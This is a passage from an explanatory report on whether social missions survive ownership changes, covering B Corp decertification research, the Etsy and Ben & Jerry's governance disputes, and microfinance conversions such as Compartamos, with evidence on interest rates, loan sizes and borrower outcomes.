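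Nothing in the case suggests that they plan to do this, or that MPower has changed whom it lends to. If MPower did change its lending, the remaining shareholders would find it hard to object. The dilution divides their stakes by about five, so an investor who held 5% before the rescue would have about 1% after full conversion, below the 2% needed to sue over the balancing duty.

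## Do certified B Corps hold their missions when investors or new owners press?

B Lab's certification cannot hold a company to its mission once its owners no longer want to pursue it, because they can give up the certification. American companies have been far more likely to drop it after a change of ownership. But companies also drop it for ordinary reasons such as cost, and researchers can seldom tell these companies apart from those whose conduct has worsened.

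Two well-known cases are more informative than the statistics. The online marketplace Etsy gave up its certification after investors pushed for lower costs and the board replaced the chief executive. The ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's had stronger protection than certification, because a contract gave an independent board authority over its social mission. By late 2026, the directors who had fought the parent company were no longer on that board.

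### What B Lab requires

For most of its history, B Lab required a company to score at least 80 out of 200 on its questionnaire and to requalify about every three years. Since only the total counted, a good record on the environment could make up for a poor one on pay. A company well above 80 could also lose points and stay certified. *Losing Their Religion* (Cao 2020), a doctoral thesis at the University of Alberta, reports an average score of 99 in the renewal records it assembled for American companies, 19 points above the threshold.

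B Lab published new standards in April 2025. *An Exploratory Analysis of B-Corp Decertification Patterns* (Peprah and Baker, 2025) describes them as the biggest rewrite in the organization's 18-year history. The new standards replace the total score with minimum requirements in seven areas, including climate, human rights and fair work, which makes it harder for a company to offset weakness in one area with strength in another. The studies of departures and business results described below all use data from the old system, so they cannot show whether the new one works better.

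B Lab also required most certified companies to become benefit corporations where a law provided for that form. They had to do so within four years of the law taking effect or two years of first certifying, whichever came later. Listed companies and wholly owned subsidiaries faced on-site reviews and had to disclose more. A company that changed hands had to recertify within 90 days.

B Lab's only sanction is to withhold the label, so it cannot stop a sale, reverse layoffs or reinstate a chief executive. A company that became a benefit corporation to satisfy B Lab remains one after its certification ends, but its shareholders can usually vote to change that legal status. In practice, certification restrains owners only if they expect to lose customers, staff or reputation by dropping it.

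### Which companies leave

Peprah and Baker used B Lab's data on 4,195 companies that certified between 2008 and 2020. About a quarter of them (1,026) were no longer certified. The share was 30% in North America and 14% in Europe and Central Asia.

In most comparisons, including among American companies and within industries, Peprah and Baker found no significant difference in scores between the companies that left and those that stayed. Where there was a significant difference, the companies that left had mostly scored higher, as in Europe and among companies with 10 to 49 employees. One might expect them to have scored lower if they had left because their conduct had deteriorated.

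This comparison can't show that leaving has little to do with conduct, because B Lab does not publish a company's new score if it is below the required 80 points. Suppose a company scores 95, then cuts its parental leave and environmental spending, and scores 70 three years later. The data show a company that left with a score of 95. Because the comparison uses scores from before any such decline, it would probably find little difference even if every leaver had drifted badly.

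The data also do not record whether a company chose to leave or failed the assessment. Peprah and Baker try to infer this from how often each company had certified, arguing that a company with three or more successful certifications knows how to pass, so it probably left voluntarily. That is a reasonable guess about some companies, but an experienced company can also fail because it has changed. Another weakness is that their statistical method assumes a company's score affects its chance of leaving only through the number of times it certifies. A company that barely passed with 81 is closer to failing next time than one with 120, particularly since B Lab made the assessment harder with each new version. Cao did find a small direct link, with 20 extra points lowering the odds of leaving by about 11%.

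Companies have many reasons to give up B Corp certification that don't involve treating anyone worse. The annual fee ranged from $1,000 to $50,000 depending on company size, and the paperwork could take months. Peprah and Baker cite a 2021 study by Yeonsoo Kim in which 65% of the companies that left did so after a single cycle, which suggests that many tried the label and decided it was not worth the trouble. They also cite a study in which small organic producers gave up an expensive certification but kept farming organically. Cao found that American companies were more likely to leave when their state or industry had many other B Corps, perhaps because the label no longer set them apart.

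Giving up certification is therefore a poor measure of mission drift. It counts an organic farmer who leaves because of the paperwork as a failure, and it misses a company that stays certified while its score falls from 110 points to 85.

It is more useful as a measure of whether owners still want the label, and Cao's thesis has the most relevant finding on this. Cao tracked the 2,026 American companies that certified between May 2007 and December 2019 through 3,643 renewal periods. The company left in 22% of those periods. After a change of ownership, the odds of leaving were about 19 times higher, with other recorded differences held constant. At those odds, a company that would otherwise have a 20% chance of leaving would have about an 83% chance.

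The size of the effect is uncertain because ownership changed in only about 1% of the records. The figures are consistent with anything from roughly 9 to 41 times the odds. The cause is also uncertain. New owners may care less about the mission, but B Lab also requires companies to recertify within 90 days of a sale, when managers are busy with other work. Some companies do stay certified after a sale. IceStone, whose founders sold it in 2011, was still certified when Cao wrote, although White Dog, which Judy Wicks transferred to a new owner in 2009, dropped its certification.

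The thesis has less evidence on pressure from investors who don't take over the whole company. Cao put listed companies and wholly owned subsidiaries in one group and found that their odds of leaving were about double those of other companies. But this group too made up only about 1% of the records, and a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Does the label pay, and does it change conduct?

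New owners would have a financial reason to keep the certification if it made the company more profitable. Several studies have tested for this effect by comparing certified companies with similar uncertified ones.

Paelman, Van Cauwenberge and Vander Bauwhede (2021), in *The Impact of B Corp Certification on Growth*, matched each of 129 European companies that certified between 2013 and 2018 with an uncertified company from the same country and industry, of similar size, age and debt. They compared how the two groups' growth changed from up to six years before certification to five years after it. Turnover growth rose at the certified companies relative to the others, and the gap widened with time. The method controls for lasting differences between companies, such as a more idealistic founder. It can't rule out that the faster growth came from something else that changed around the time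 of certification, since a company might well seek the label just as it is preparing to expand.

The pandemic tested B Corps under harsher conditions. *The Role of B Corp Certification in Uncertain Times* (Podrecca, Cantele and Orzes, 2026) matched 87 Italian B Corps with 87 similar companies and compared their results in 2020 and 2021 with those of 2019. In 2020 the typical B Corp's sales growth was about 12 percentage points better than its peers' results would have predicted. By 2021 the sales advantage was no longer statistically significant, but the typical B Corp's return on assets was 3.8 percentage points better than predicted. The paper also reports that B Corps were more efficient in 2021, but that result depends on a one-sided test, which looks only for an advantage. It would not be statistically significant at the usual threshold under the more common two-sided test.

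The earlier studies that Podrecca and colleagues review are less favourable. Some found that sales grew faster after certification, others found that growth slowed, and most of those that looked at profitability found no effect. So an owner interested only in money might keep the certification or drop it, depending on the company.

Customers seem to respond to B Corp certification. *Substantive and Subjective*, a 2026 conference paper, used a matched sample of 940 firms and found that customers rated certified companies 16% to 22% higher than conventional ones. In the paper's laboratory experiments, people also rated identical products higher when they came from a certified company. Losing the label could therefore hurt a consumer brand, and certification relies on that kind of pressure. But if customers prefer the same product because of its label, their ratings are not good evidence that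 the company behaves better.

All of these studies measure business results. A company could grow faster and survive a pandemic while paying its cleaners less than before.

The evidence on social conduct before and after certification is harder to interpret. Peprah and Baker report that companies generally score higher each time they recertify. Part of this may be real improvement, but scores could also rise because companies that fell below 80 points have dropped out of the record and the rest have had practice at the questionnaire. Podrecca and colleagues cite one study that found more socially responsible actions after certification and another that cast doubt on whether certification helps companies advance towards the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals. Research on other voluntary labels, summarized by Cao, is just as mixed. American ski resorts that joined an environmental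 programme performed no better than resorts that stayed out, but Canadian forestry companies that adopted the environmental standard ISO 14001 improved their logging practices.

A convincing test would need a measure that does not come from B Lab, such as injury rates or wages in government records, and would follow certified and uncertified companies from before certification through any later sale. Researchers could also compare companies that scored just under 80 with those that scored just over it, since the two groups should be nearly alike apart from certification. *Substantive and Subjective* makes this kind of comparison for customer ratings. Doing the same for injuries or wages would come much closer to showing whether certified companies keep to their missions.

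### Etsy

Etsy, an online marketplace for handmade and vintage goods, became a certified B Corp in 2012 and went public in April 2015 at $16 a share. Its ordinary shares carried one vote each, and its charter included no public benefit. The share price nearly doubled on the first day but had fallen to less than half the offer price by early 2016. The company lost $54 million in 2015 and $30 million in 2016.

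In May 2017 the hedge fund black-and-white Capital, which owned about 2% of Etsy's shares, publicly demanded lower spending and asked the board to consider selling the company. The same day, Etsy announced that Josh Silverman, a director who had once run Skype, would replace Chad Dickerson as chief executive, and that it would cut 80 jobs. More cuts in June brought the total to about 22% of the workforce. The cuts included the team that ran the company's social and environmental programmes, as David Gelles reported in the *New York Times* that November.

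To keep its certification, Etsy then had to become a benefit corporation. Delaware, where it was incorporated, had adopted its benefit corporation law in 2013, so B Lab's four-year deadline fell in 2017. At the time, converting required the votes of two-thirds of the shares, and no company had converted after going public. In November, Silverman announced that Etsy would not convert and would let its certification lapse.

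Etsy's commitment thus ended because of the requirement meant to make it last, a few months after the activists arrived. B Lab could have waived the rule, but then it would have been certifying a company whose owners had declined to bind themselves. Etsy's reason for leaving also seems to have been unusual, since in Cao's study the passage of a benefit corporation law had no detectable effect on how many companies left.

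People who think Etsy lost its mission point to the timing. Within seven months of investors demanding savings, the company had dismissed the staff responsible for its social goals and dropped the only outside check on those goals. It soon also charged more to its sellers, the people it had always said it existed to help. Etsy's commission on a $100 sale rose from $3.50 in 2017 to $5 in 2018 and $6.50 in 2022, when thousands of sellers closed their shops for a week in protest.

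Others think Silverman repaired a failing company. A marketplace that keeps losing money will eventually be of no use to its sellers, and Etsy had been spending heavily on projects that did little for them. It made a profit of about $77 million in 2018. The value of goods sold on the site grew by about 15% in 2017 and by 21% in 2018. Etsy also kept some of its environmental commitments, and in 2019 it began paying to offset the carbon emissions from shipping its sellers' goods.

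The case for a repair is strongest on the finances, although sales had already been growing by about 19% a year under Dickerson, so sellers were hardly facing collapse. Someone who cared only about the sellers might well have accepted the layoffs and even the first fee increase if the money brought in more buyers, but it's harder to see why they would have given up the certification. The best answer is that shareholders would probably have voted down the conversion it required, in which case Etsy had already lost the certification when it went public without a legal commitment.

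Certification also didn't prevent earlier changes at Etsy. In 2013, when it was certified and still private, the company began letting sellers use outside manufacturers, which many sellers saw as a betrayal of its commitment to handmade goods. The new policy may have been a sensible adaptation, since successful craftspeople can't make everything themselves. But it changed what Etsy sold more than anything the activists asked for, and neither B Lab nor the stock market played a part in it.

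### Ben & Jerry's

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded their ice cream company in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign for social causes. In 2000, when the company was publicly traded, the consumer goods group Unilever offered $43.60 a share, nearly 25% above the market price. Neither founder wanted to sell, according to The Seattle Times' *$326 million persuades Ben & Jerry's to sell out* (2000), but shareholders were pressing them to accept.

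The merger agreement had unusual terms. It kept a separate board for Ben & Jerry's, with a majority independent of Unilever. This board was primarily responsible for preserving and developing the company's social mission and protecting the essential elements of the brand. Unilever controlled finances and operations and could appoint or remove the chief executive after consulting the board. Food Online (2000) reported that two directors could sue Unilever, at Unilever's expense, if it broke the agreement.

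On paper, this arrangement was much stronger than B Lab's certification, which Ben & Jerry's received only in 2012. The board did not depend on a shareholder vote, and Unilever could not end the arrangement by declining to renew it. It lasted about two decades without a public breakdown. But the contract left the boundary between the two sides' powers unclear, because almost any statement about a social issue affects sales and almost any decision about where to sell ice cream can affect the brand.

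The boundary became important in July 2021, when Ben & Jerry's announced it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Several American states responded by selling or restricting their investments in Unilever. The decision affected only a small part of one brand's sales, but it had become expensive for the whole group, which gave Unilever far more reason to resist it than the lost ice cream revenue did.

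The board had been able to announce a boycott, but in 2022 Unilever sold the affected Israeli business to its local licensee, who continued to sell the ice cream in the West Bank under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names. Ben & Jerry's sued to stop the sale, a judge refused to block it while the case continued, and the two sides settled that December.

Ben & Jerry's sued Unilever again in November 2024. Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026) reports that the company accused Unilever of suppressing its protests against the war in Gaza and its planned criticism of Donald Trump, and later of ousting a chief executive who supported its activism. Ben & Jerry's also said Unilever had failed to make payments due under the 2022 settlement, including $2 million to support Palestinian almond farmers. Unilever denied censoring the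 company and said the chief executive had resigned voluntarily.

Greenfield resigned in September 2025 after 47 years, saying that the independence the founders had negotiated was gone. Three months later, Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company. Unilever kept a 19.9% stake, according to Reuters' *Ben & Jerry's Foundation joins lawsuit challenging The Magnum Ice Cream Company* (2026), and Ben & Jerry's became a Magnum subsidiary.

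New rules then limited Ben & Jerry's directors to nine years and counted years already served, which removed three of them, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal. By late January 2026 six of the eight directors had gone, and the two who remained had links to Magnum or Unilever, as Bloomberg Law's *Ben & Jerry's Independent Directors Edged Out in Magnum Feud* (2026) reported. The former directors call this a purge. Unilever says it was a lawful application of the governance rules, according to BakeryAndSnacks' *Ben & Jerry's and Unilever's court battle enters a decisive phase* (2026).

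Term limits are common on company boards, and many governance specialists recommend them, but applying them retroactively during a lawsuit is less common. Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026) reported that Magnum has since accused Mittal of abusive behaviour and of creating a toxic culture. She is suing Magnum and Unilever for defamation and says they tried to discredit her for supporting Palestinian rights. No court has ruled on either side's claims.

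On August 21, 2026, federal judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in the main lawsuit and part of an eighth, largely because he found that the plaintiffs weren't entitled to bring them. He held that under the plain meaning of the merger agreement, neither the independent directors nor the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a charity the company funds, could sue on the company's behalf, even over the appointment and removal of directors. The directors could still challenge the new eligibility rules for board members and pursue the missed payments in their own names. The right to sue, which had seemed impressive in 2000, was much narrower than the founders' supporters had believed.

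The directors had argued in a June brief, Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Opposition to TMICC Motion to Dismiss* (2026), that this reading would subordinate the board's "primary" authority to the parent. They had a point, because a board that cannot go to court over its powers depends on the parent's goodwill. But courts apply a contract as written, and this one apparently did not give the directors the remedy they needed.

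Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors and signalled that it would replace the foundation entirely. The directors have experience in areas such as civil rights, economic equity and free speech, so they appear qualified (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026, *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*) that the company had appointed them improperly and that management was undermining the mission's independence. A spokesperson replied that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the governance that the merger agreement required.

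The foundation had warned in July that it could not continue unless its funding was restored. Magnum said then that it was "firmly committed" to providing the money, according to Harvey (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*. By December the foundation planned to close by the end of the year, and Magnum called the foundation's account a mischaracterization. The foundation was part of the social mission, but its money came from the business the parent controlled, so the parent could do a lot to affect that mission without changing it directly.

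Ben & Jerry's may still be committed to its causes. Jochanan Senf, its chief executive since 2025, told Brady (2026), in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns against the owner*, about the company's work on refugee support in Britain and a "Love Not Hate" campaign in Europe. He had also published a commentary on democracy before the American midterm elections. Senf wants to be able to show that farmers are better off for supplying Ben & Jerry's, and if he publishes the figures, they would be better evidence than slogans. Sales rose by 9% in the first nine months of 2026, which counts against Cohen's claim that Magnum is destroying the brand but is weak evidence of whether the company is keeping to its mission.

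The remaining campaigns are also ones that management is willing to run. Cohen complained in June that Magnum was preventing the brand from criticizing Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry's co-founder says brand being 'destroyed' by Magnum* (2026), and Magnum replied that Ben & Jerry's was still a bold voice for social justice. The independent board mattered most when it wanted something that would cost the parent money, as it did in 2021. If the new directors ever take such a position, Magnum's response will show whether the board has any of the authority the founders thought they had secured.

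## What happened to borrowers when microfinance charities became companies?

Microfinance lenders make small loans to people whom ordinary banks turn away. Most began as charities, but since 1992, when a Bolivian nonprofit became the bank BancoSol, dozens have converted into companies with shareholders. After converting, they usually reached more borrowers and made larger loans. Their interest rates tended to fall, though conversion may not have been the reason. In several studies, women became a smaller share of their customers. It is still unclear whether poor borrowers ended up better or worse off, because nearly all the evidence comes from lenders' records rather than from borrowers.

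### Compartamos

Compartamos began in 1990 as a Mexican charity that lent to poor women, mostly in the countryside. Over the next decade aid agencies and Mexican donors gave it $4.3 million in grants and very cheap loans. By 2000 it had about 60,000 borrowers. To raise commercial money and grow faster, the charity and several investors set up a for-profit finance company and moved the lending into it. The company became a bank in 2006, and on April 20, 2007, its owners sold about 30% of the shares on the stock market.

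The fullest account of the sale is Richard Rosenberg's paper for CGAP (2007), a microfinance research and donor group based at the World Bank. CGAP had given the charity $2 million. The owners had originally paid about $6 million for all their shares, and they sold less than a third of them for about $450 million, a return of roughly 100% a year over eight years. None of this money went to the bank, because the owners were selling shares they already held.

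| Owner | Stake before the sale | Received |
|---|---|---|
| The original charity | 39.2% | over $100 million |
| ACCION, a US nonprofit that supports microfinance | 18.1% | about $135 million |
| International Finance Corporation, part of the World Bank Group | 10.6% | about $40 million |
| Directors, managers and other private investors | 32.2% | about $150 million |

The private investors also kept shares worth about $300 million at the sale price.

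CGAP concluded that donors' money had not reached these private investors. Nearly all the grants had gone to the two nonprofits, which used some of the money to buy shares and kept the gains for charitable work. The original charity planned to spend its gains mainly on health and nutrition for poor Mexicans. The non-distribution constraint therefore kept the donors' money in charitable use, but it did not protect borrowers from the high interest rates that had made the shares so valuable.

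The Nobel laureate Muhammad Yunus said he was "shocked" by the sale and predicted a backlash against microfinance. *Microfinance Meets the Market* (Cull et al., 2009) explains that he thought it unconscionable to extract such high interest and large profits from some of Mexico's poorest people.

### Where the interest went

In 2005 Compartamos earned about 88 pesos a year for every 100 pesos it had out on loan. CGAP's figures show how it used them:

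| | Pesos per 100 on loan | Share of income |
|---|---|---|
| Operating costs, such as staff and offices | 36.4 | 41% |
| Cost of the money it borrowed | 13.6 | 15% |
| Provisions for bad loans | 3.4 | 4% |
| Company taxes | 11.3 | 13% |
| Profit | 23.6 | 27% |

Borrowers paid more than this because Mexico charged value-added tax of about 15% on the interest, which brought the total to roughly 100% a year. The tax had applied only since the lending moved to a for-profit company, so conversion directly raised the price of a loan.

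David Roodman worked through a typical 16-week loan in *Does Compartamos Charge 195% Interest?* (Center for Global Development, 2011). A woman borrows 1,000 pesos and makes 16 weekly payments of 72.25 pesos, for a total of 1,156 pesos. Of the extra 156 pesos, about 134 are interest and 22 are tax.

That looks like 13.4% interest, but she starts repaying in the first week, so her average debt is only a little more than half the original sum. The interest is 24.3% of that average over 16 weeks, or about 79% over a year (92% with tax). If she could have invested each payment in her business instead, the loan cost her even more, and compounding the rate to account for this gives 148%. The 195% in the title also counts savings that borrowers were supposed to set aside. Roodman later left these out because Compartamos could not enforce the requirement.

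If Compartamos divided the 134 pesos of interest in the same proportions as in 2005, about 55 paid its operating costs, 21 went to its own lenders, 5 covered bad loans and 17 went on company taxes. The remaining 36 were profit. (By 2011 its rates had come down, so the real profit was probably smaller.)

Compartamos's loans would have been expensive even if it had made no profit, because a small loan takes nearly as much staff time as a large one. CGAP estimated that the company's interest income would have fallen from 86% of its loans to 68% if it had earned 15% on its owners' capital, as a typical Mexican bank did, instead of 55%. Inefficiency does not seem to explain the remaining 68%, since Compartamos had 197 borrowers per employee, compared with an average of 127 for microfinance lenders worldwide.

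Conversion did not cause the high rates either. In 1995, when Compartamos was still a small charity, it raised its rates above 100% in response to a currency crisis and high inflation. After inflation subsided, its managers kept rates high to pay for growth, because they wanted to reach a million poor women as fast as possible. Other Mexican nonprofits also charged high rates, with FINCA at 89% and Pro Mujer at 67% on CGAP's list. Karlan and Zinman (2013), in *Long-Run Price Elasticities of Demand for Credit*, note no clear relationship between a Mexican microlender's ownership and its rates.

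Conversion changed who could gain from the surplus. As a charity, Compartamos overcharged its existing borrowers to reach new ones, and whatever it earned had to stay in charitable use. Ashta and Hudon (2009) argue in *To whom should we be fair?* that fairness to one group in the Compartamos case often came at the expense of another, but existing and new borrowers were both poor women. After 2000, the same high rates also increased the value of shares that managers and other private investors owned. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model, once insiders can take the surplus in cash, they have less reason to restrain themselves.

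### Did growth require such high profits?

Compartamos's defenders point out that it reached far more people as a company. Its number of borrowers grew by an average of 24% a year between 1996 and 2000 and by 46% a year over the next six years, reaching 616,528 at the end of 2006. ACCION said that reinvested profits had nearly doubled the number of borrowers in three years and that nothing else could have done so. It also said that the proceeds of the share sale came from investors, not from poor borrowers. According to the Star Tribune (2008), Compartamos even argued that making a large profit was the best way for microfinance to help the poor.

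Lewis (2008) took the opposite view, that the bank had achieved its commercial success at the expense of its social mission. CGAP took a position between the two. It thought fast growth was defensible because poor people who wanted loans would otherwise have had to wait years for them, but it doubted that existing borrowers needed to pay for so much of the growth. By the end of 2006, reinvested profits had financed about 41% of the company's assets. Its debt was only 1.35 times its owners' capital, which left room to borrow more, and investors with social aims were competing to put money into lenders like it. Compartamos could have sold them new shares and charged its customers less, although this would have diluted the existing owners' stakes.

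CGAP also answered ACCION's point about the source of the money. The new investors paid 12 times the shares' book value largely because they expected the profits to continue, and those profits came from borrowers.

An experiment that began weeks after the sale supports some of these doubts. Karlan and Zinman divided the country into 80 regions and randomly assigned each to a permanent cut of either 10 or 20 percentage points in Compartamos's main loan rate, starting in May 2007. Over the next 29 months, Compartamos attracted more borrowers and lent more in the regions with the larger cut, and the difference grew. By the third year, a 1% lower rate increased lending by nearly 3%. The cost of serving the extra customers cancelled out the extra income, so profits were about the same in both groups.

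The second 10-point cut therefore seems to have brought loans to more people at no cost to shareholders, although the estimate of profits is too imprecise to rule out a modest loss. The experiment cannot show whether Compartamos could have afforded a larger cut. It also began after the share sale, when the bank had easier access to capital than in its early years. Still, the result weakens the claim that the bank needed rates as high as it charged in 2007 to keep growing. It also shows that a listed company could reduce its rates, although the public criticism may have given it a reason to.

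Before the sale, ACCION, the International Finance Corporation and the charity together held about two-thirds of Compartamos's shares. Their failure to insist on lower rates troubled CGAP more than anything else in the company's history, though CGAP acknowledged that its own grant had set no limit on future rates or profits. Compartamos had owners with a social mission but no mission lock governing how they voted. The sale reduced their combined stake to just under half, and the new investors had paid a price that made sense only if profits rose well above their 2006 level.

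### What the loans did for borrowers

The argument over interest rates is harder to settle because the loans neither made borrowers much richer nor left them deep in debt. *Microcredit Impacts* (Angelucci, Karlan and Zinman, 2015) measured the effects of Compartamos loans in north-central Sonora, near the Arizona border, where the bank had not lent before. The researchers divided the area into 238 neighbourhoods and rural communities, and Compartamos offered loans, which cost about 110% a year, in a randomly chosen half of them. An independent survey firm later interviewed 16,560 women who had a business, wanted to start one or would consider borrowing. Where loans were offered, the women had been able to borrow for an average of 27 months. Compartamos helped to fund the research, but the researchers kept control of the analysis.

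The researchers looked at 37 outcomes, from business profits to happiness, and found no dramatic change in any of them. Businesses in the areas with loans had higher sales and costs but no detectable increase in profit. Household income did not measurably change either. Women had slightly more say in household decisions, and families were somewhat less likely to sell belongings to pay a debt. The researchers found little sign that the loans had hurt the people who were worst off, but could not rule it out.

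The trial was better at detecting large effects than small ones. About 19% of the women surveyed in areas with access had borrowed from Compartamos, compared with 6% in the other areas, where some borrowers had given a relative's or workplace address. With a gap of only 13 percentage points, a loan that raised a borrower's income by 10% would have made average income among the women surveyed only about 1.3% higher in the areas with access, a difference too small to detect reliably, even in a survey this large.

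The results weaken the strongest claims on both sides. Compartamos doesn't seem to have lifted its customers out of poverty, but its loans weren't ruining most of them either, even at interest rates that Yunus considered unconscionable.

The trial does not test the effect of conversion, because the same for-profit bank offered all the loans, nine years after the lending had moved into a company. The comparison group lived in places where Compartamos was not yet operating. Testing conversion would require a third group of neighbourhoods served by a Compartamos that had remained a charity, and no such lender existed. It might have charged less, or grown too slowly to reach Sonora. Trials in other countries, including one of Al Amana, a nonprofit lender in Morocco, found similarly modest effects. This makes it less likely that the for-profit form explains the disappointing results in Mexico,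 but the two countries and their lenders differ in too many other ways for the comparison to settle the question.

### What happened to lenders on average

*From NGOs to Banks* (D'Espallier, Goedecke and colleagues, 2017) studied 66 microfinance lenders that converted, using data from 1993 to 2011. The interest they earned on their loans fell from an average of 39.5% a year before conversion to 33.6% afterwards. Operating costs fell even more, from 31.1% of loans to 21.8%. The average loan rose from $566 to $1,368, and the median from $257 to $652.

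Some of this would have happened anyway, since lenders become more efficient as they grow and interest rates had begun to fall about three years before the typical conversion. To isolate the effect of conversion, D'Espallier and colleagues used the lenders' years as charities to estimate how each one's income and costs varied with its size, age, number of borrowers and national economy. They then compared projections based on these patterns with what happened after conversion. They estimate that conversion lowered interest income by 3.9 percentage points and operating costs by 1.1 points over roughly the next seven years.

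The projections assume that what was true of a young charity would still be true of a much larger lender years later, and some are hard to believe. For example, they predict that by the seventh year after conversion, the lenders would have been losing 17% a year on their owners' capital if they had stayed charities. The lenders actually earned about 15%, so the estimated gain from conversion is 32 percentage points, even though returns were no higher than in the year they converted.

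The interest-rate result also depends on the method. In most of the alternative versions that D'Espallier and colleagues tried, interest income still fell by around 4 to 7 points. But when they estimated each year from 2002 to 2006 separately, the effect shrank to 0.12 points. The estimates for operating costs ranged from a fall of 7 points to a rise of 2. The study had no comparison group of lenders that remained charities, so it is hard to choose between the versions.

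A fall in average interest rates also does not necessarily mean that anyone paid less for the same loan. Suppose it costs a lender $20 to arrange and collect any loan. That is 20% of a $100 loan but 4% of a $500 one, so the lender can charge a lower rate on the larger loan and still make more money. If it moves towards larger loans, its average rate and its costs per dollar lent will both fall, even if people who borrow $100 pay the same rate as before. D'Espallier and colleagues acknowledge that larger loans may partly explain why interest rates fell.

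Conversion helped some lenders offer savings accounts, which charities in many countries cannot legally provide. The average number of depositors per lender rose from about 8,000 to 53,000, but a few large institutions accounted for most of the increase. The median lender went from no depositors to about 100.

Women's World Banking, a nonprofit network that supports lenders to poor women, did have a comparison group. Frank, in *Stemming the Tide of Mission Drift* (2008), compared 27 lenders that had converted, most of them since 2002, with about 25 similar ones that had not:

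| | Converted, 2002 | Converted, 2006 | Not converted, 2002 | Not converted, 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of borrowers | 35,000 | 131,000 | 40,000 | 82,000 |
| Average total lending | $26 million | $97 million | $20 million | $43 million |
| Average loan size | $867 | $975 | $303 | $557 |

The lenders that converted grew much faster than those that did not. They also made larger loans, but this looks like a selection effect. About two-thirds of them converted in 2002 or later, so in 2002 many were still charities or had only just become companies. Their average loan that year was already nearly three times as large as at the lenders that did not convert. After 2002, loan size rose faster at the lenders that did not convert.

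In the study's best-known finding, women's share of borrowers fell from 88% two years before conversion to 60% four years after it. At the comparison lenders, the share rose slightly over the period, to 78%. Many of the converted lenders had been founded to serve women, so the drop is the study's strongest sign of mission drift.

But the figures probably exaggerate the change. Part of the decline came before conversion, as women were already down to a little over three-quarters of borrowers in the year lenders converted. As Frank points out, the mix of lenders also changed from year to year. The database covered five years, 2002 to 2006, while the comparison spans seven years of a lender's life. Unless Women's World Banking added older figures for some lenders, no lender can appear at both ends, and the fall from 88% to 60% compares recently converted lenders with others that converted earlier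 and may always have served more men. Frank also tested statistically whether conversion caused the changes, but the sample was too small to give a clear answer.

Even if the fall in women's share was real, the converted lenders grew so quickly that they served more women than before. By 2006 they had on average twice as many female borrowers as the comparison lenders. That is progress if the mission is to reach as many poor women as possible, but the falling share matters more if the mission is to be an institution for women, with products and staff chosen with them in mind. We can't tell from the lenders' records which mission the founders intended.

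D'Espallier and colleagues summarize two other studies with broadly similar results. Chahine and Tannir (2010) matched 68 converted lenders with 68 that had not converted and found that the converted lenders had more borrowers and larger loans. Wagenaar (2014) used a panel of more than a thousand lenders and found that after conversion, loans became larger and the share of borrowers who were women fell. Only 59 of those lenders had converted, so the evidence on conversion is more limited than the size of the panel suggests. Selection is a problem here too, since lenders often convert because they already want to expand.

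The finding that converted lenders make larger loans is therefore fairly consistent, but the evidence that conversion caused this is weaker. It is also hard to tell what larger loans mean for the poor.

### Do larger loans mean richer borrowers?

Few lenders measure their customers' incomes, so researchers use average loan size, which lenders report routinely, as a rough substitute. But the average can rise for at least two reasons other than a shift to richer customers.

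Average loan size can rise because the same borrowers take larger loans as they establish a record of repayment. In the Sonora trial, women's first loans from Compartamos averaged 3,946 pesos, while the average across all loans was 6,462. If a lender stopped recruiting, its average would rise as its existing customers moved on to second and third loans. Fast growth lowers the average because it brings in many first-time borrowers. This may help to explain why loan size grew faster at the slower-growing charities in Frank's study, though she did not have the data to test it.

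Lenders may also add better-off customers without dropping poorer ones, and use the profit on large loans to subsidize small ones. If a lender with 1,000 customers who borrow $100 each adds 250 who borrow $700 each, its average loan rises from $100 to $220, although every poor customer still has a loan. MI-BOSPO, a Bosnian charity that lent only to women, was considering a similar approach as it prepared to become a company. Its chief executive, Nejira Nalic, told Women's World Banking that women's first loans were usually too small to be very profitable, so it might have to lend to men as well to keep serving women. She expected men to make up no more than 20% to 25% of customers. Adding them would raise MI-BOSPO's average loan and lower women's share of customers, so both standard measures would show drift even if it served as many women as before.

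The economists Beatriz Armendáriz and Ariane Szafarz discussed both explanations in a 2011 paper on mission drift. They argued that a lender can also drift for other reasons, depending on how much more it costs to serve the poor and how many poor people live in its region. The same rise in average loan size could therefore be drift in one country and ordinary growth in another.

Compartamos shows how hard it is to tell these explanations apart. Its average loan rose from $127 in 1999 to $440 in 2006, which some critics took as proof that it was leaving the poor behind. CGAP was not convinced. Some years earlier, Compartamos had decided that its limit on first loans was unnecessarily low, and when it let new customers choose an amount, nearly all took the largest. The old loans had apparently been smaller than poor women wanted. The company must have known that larger loans were also more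 profitable, but that does not mean it was turning away people who wanted small ones.

CGAP suggested looking at where a lender opens its branches, since location seemed one of the best guides to how poor its customers are. If a lender moves its branches from villages to prosperous suburbs, cross-subsidy becomes a less plausible explanation for its larger loans. Surveying new customers' incomes every year, before and after conversion, and counting how many existing small borrowers keep their loans would be better still. None of the conversion studies described here did this. Until researchers do, a rise in average loan size is a reason to investigate a lender, but isn't enough by itself to show that the lender has abandoned its mission.

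Charities also convert in different ways, and averages hide the differences. CARD Bank in the Philippines began as a charity that planned to become a bank owned by the women who borrowed from it. It raised its capital from members' savings and its own earnings, without outside investors. In 2008 all its borrowers were still women, and its members held 29% of the shares. Its founders sat on the board to protect the mission. One lender is not enough to show that this arrangement works in general, but CARD's owners, unlike those of Compartamos, included borrowers who would themselves have paid any increase in interest rates.

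### SKS and the crisis in Andhra Pradesh

The Indian lender SKS began as a charity in the late 1990s, became a for-profit company in 2005 and sold shares to the public in August 2010. Two months later, after newspapers had linked a series of suicides to debt and aggressive collection, the state of Andhra Pradesh severely restricted microlending. Most borrowers in the state stopped repaying, and the industry there collapsed.

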